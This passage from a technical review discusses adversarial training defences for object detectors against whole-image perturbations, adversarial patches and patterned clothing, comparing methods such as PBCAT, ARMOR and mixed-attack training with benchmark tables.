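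Li and colleagues suggest that the base network matters so much because perturbations grow as they pass through the layers, so suppressing them early helps. They tested this on a ResNet-50 image classifier by adversarially training either the first or the second half of its layers and freezing the rest. Under PGD with a budget of 4, accuracy was 38.6% when they trained the first half and 9.9% when they trained the second. This supports the explanation, although both halves would be part of a detector's base network.

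### Patches and printed clothing

All these detectors were trained and tested on faint changes to the whole image. Someone who wants to hide from a surveillance camera would more likely wear a printed pattern, which covers less of the image but can change that part much more. *PBCAT*, which shares two authors with the re-evaluation, tests whether robustness to faint changes carries over to such patterns.

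The tests measure how well detectors find people under three attacks. AdvPatch places a square pattern on each person. AdvTexture covers clothing with a repeating pattern, and AdvCaT does the same with a pattern that resembles camouflage. For the two clothing attacks, the researchers rendered a 3D person wearing the pattern and used photographs of real places as backgrounds. They optimized the attacks against each detector together with any defence it used.

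PBCAT itself is a training method that combines patches with faint perturbations of the whole image:

$$x^{adv}=x+M\odot\delta_p+\delta_g,\qquad \|\delta_p\|_\infty\le 64,\quad \|\delta_g\|_\infty\le 4$$

Here $\delta_p$ is the patch perturbation, $\delta_g$ the whole-image perturbation, and $M$ a mask that is 1 where the patch applies and 0 elsewhere. For Faster R-CNN, training proceeds as follows:

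1. Choose about half of the objects in the image and place a square at a random position in each one's box. For a 100 by 100 pixel object, the square is 40 pixels wide.
2. Divide the square into 64 smaller squares, here 5 pixels wide.
3. Calculate the average size of the loss gradient in each small square and keep the 32 with the highest values. The patch now covers 800 pixels, or 8% of the object's box.
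4. Add the whole-image perturbation and train on the result.

The random position prevents the detector from using the patch to locate the box. The third step concentrates the patch on the areas where changes do the most harm, without a slow search through possible positions. The method uses a single gradient computation for the patch, the whole-image perturbation and the weight update. Training Faster R-CNN took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for Li and colleagues' recipe.

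The table gives AP50 for people. "Whole-image" means Li and colleagues' recipe, with a robust base network and a budget of 4.

| Detector | Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Standard | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | Whole-image | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| FCOS | Standard | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS | Whole-image | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
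| FCOS | PBCAT | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR | Standard | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR | Whole-image | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DN-DETR | PBCAT | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

Robustness to faint whole-image perturbations does not reliably carry over to other attacks. It helps Faster R-CNN against all three attacks, but it lowers FCOS's score under AdvPatch by 24 points and gives DN-DETR no protection against printed clothing. The FCOS result may partly reflect how well the patch was optimized against each version of the model. Even so, a good score at a perturbation budget of 4 or 8 doesn't guarantee protection from a patch.

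PBCAT has the highest score in every comparison, though it beats standard FCOS by only 4.1 points under AdvPatch. It also improves robustness to AdvTexture and AdvCaT, which cover far more of a person than the patches in its training images.

The gains required training with both square patches and whole-image perturbations. When Li, Zhu and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN with square patches alone, it scored 35.4 under AdvPatch, slightly below the standard detector, and less than 2 under either clothing attack. Adding the whole-image perturbation raised the AdvPatch score to 72.8 and the clothing scores to 24.9 and 19.5. Choosing the small squares by gradient produced most of the remaining improvement against clothing. Larger training patches didn't help against clothing, possibly because they hide too much of the object for the detector to learn from.

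The same study tested ten defences that don't rely on adversarial training, such as methods that find and remove the patch. Jedi, which looks for regions with unusually high entropy, scored highest under AdvPatch, at 64.4. None of the ten scored above 6.0 under either clothing attack, whereas whole-image adversarial training on the same Faster R-CNN scored much higher.

PBCAT seems to barely reduce accuracy on clean images in these tests, since Faster R-CNN's score on one set of photographs of people fell only from 96.2 to 95.4. But finding people in these photographs is easy, and the whole-image version scored 95.9 on them despite losing 12.9 points across COCO's 80 classes.

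The evidence from real clothing is more limited. In four videos of people wearing AdvTexture or AdvCaT outfits, the standard Faster R-CNN often missed the wearer, while the version trained with PBCAT detected them in most frames. The videos came from the attacks' developers.

### Training on a mixture of attacks

Winter and colleagues also found that combining different attacks in training gives broader protection. They fine-tuned YOLOv3 on VOC images altered by either one attack or a mixture. The table gives mAP scores for the feature-distorting attack OSFD and the mislabelling attack EBAD, with EBAD at a strength of 50 grey levels.

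| Fine-tuned on | Clean | EBAD | OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 75.8 | 28.1 | 8.3 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 53.5 | 69.1 |
| EBAD | 68.7 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 64.8 | 68.9 |

Training on the mixture protects almost as well against each attack as training on that attack alone, and its score on clean images is close to that of OSFD training. Winter and colleagues attribute this to the attacks' different goals. Mixing OSFD with CAA, another mislabelling attack, at the same 75:25 ratio helped less, with a score of 58.4 under EBAD.

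Including clean images in the training set helped little. A detector trained with CAA perturbations on only a quarter of the images scored about 2 points higher on clean images than one trained on attacked images alone, but it scored 23.0 instead of 53.0 under OSFD.

These scores are much higher than those of Li and colleagues' robust detectors, but the two sets are not directly comparable. Winter and colleagues generated their perturbed training images once, in advance, instead of attacking the current model at every update. They appear to have used the original YOLOv3 to generate the test images as well. If so, the scores measure how well the retrained detector resists perturbations made for the original model, and an attacker with access to the new weights could do more damage.

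Winter and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on clean VOC images alone raised YOLOv3's score under a weaker version of EBAD from 22.0 to 48.7. They attribute this to the closer match between training and test images, since the original detector had been trained on COCO. Another possible reason is that the perturbations no longer fitted the detector's weights. The advantage of mixing attacks may well be real, but testing it properly would require new perturbations for each fine-tuned detector.

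### When there are few labelled images

Adversarial training needs a lot of data, but the operators of a traffic camera or drone may have labelled only a few hundred images from its location. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) propose a way to train detectors for such cases without computing adversarial images. They consider an attacker who puts a printed patch on a car's roof to hide the car from an overhead camera.

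ARMOR first fine-tunes the detector on ordinary images. In the second phase, it covers part of each car with a patch of random pixels and blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes so that the detector has to rely on the cars and not their surroundings. A detector trained only on these images might learn that anything not black is a car, which would cause false detections in normal scenes, so a third phase mixes the original images back in.

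Wang and colleagues tested ARMOR with patches made for a publicly available detector and with patches optimized against the defended detector itself. In the second test, the attacker could also remove the detector's final sigmoid function, which can make gradients too small to be useful. They report that the detector's confidence stayed above 0.90 on clean images and was up to 0.32 higher under attack than with the best earlier defences. They also report that the improvement held with printed patches.

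Confidence scores can't be compared with AP50 and don't by themselves show false detections, the main risk of training on blacked-out backgrounds. The threat is also narrow, since the attacker can use only one pattern and must place it on the car. ARMOR is therefore an alternative to adversarial training for this kind of patch, but training with random patches, like training with random noise, is unlikely to protect against an attacker who can edit the whole image.
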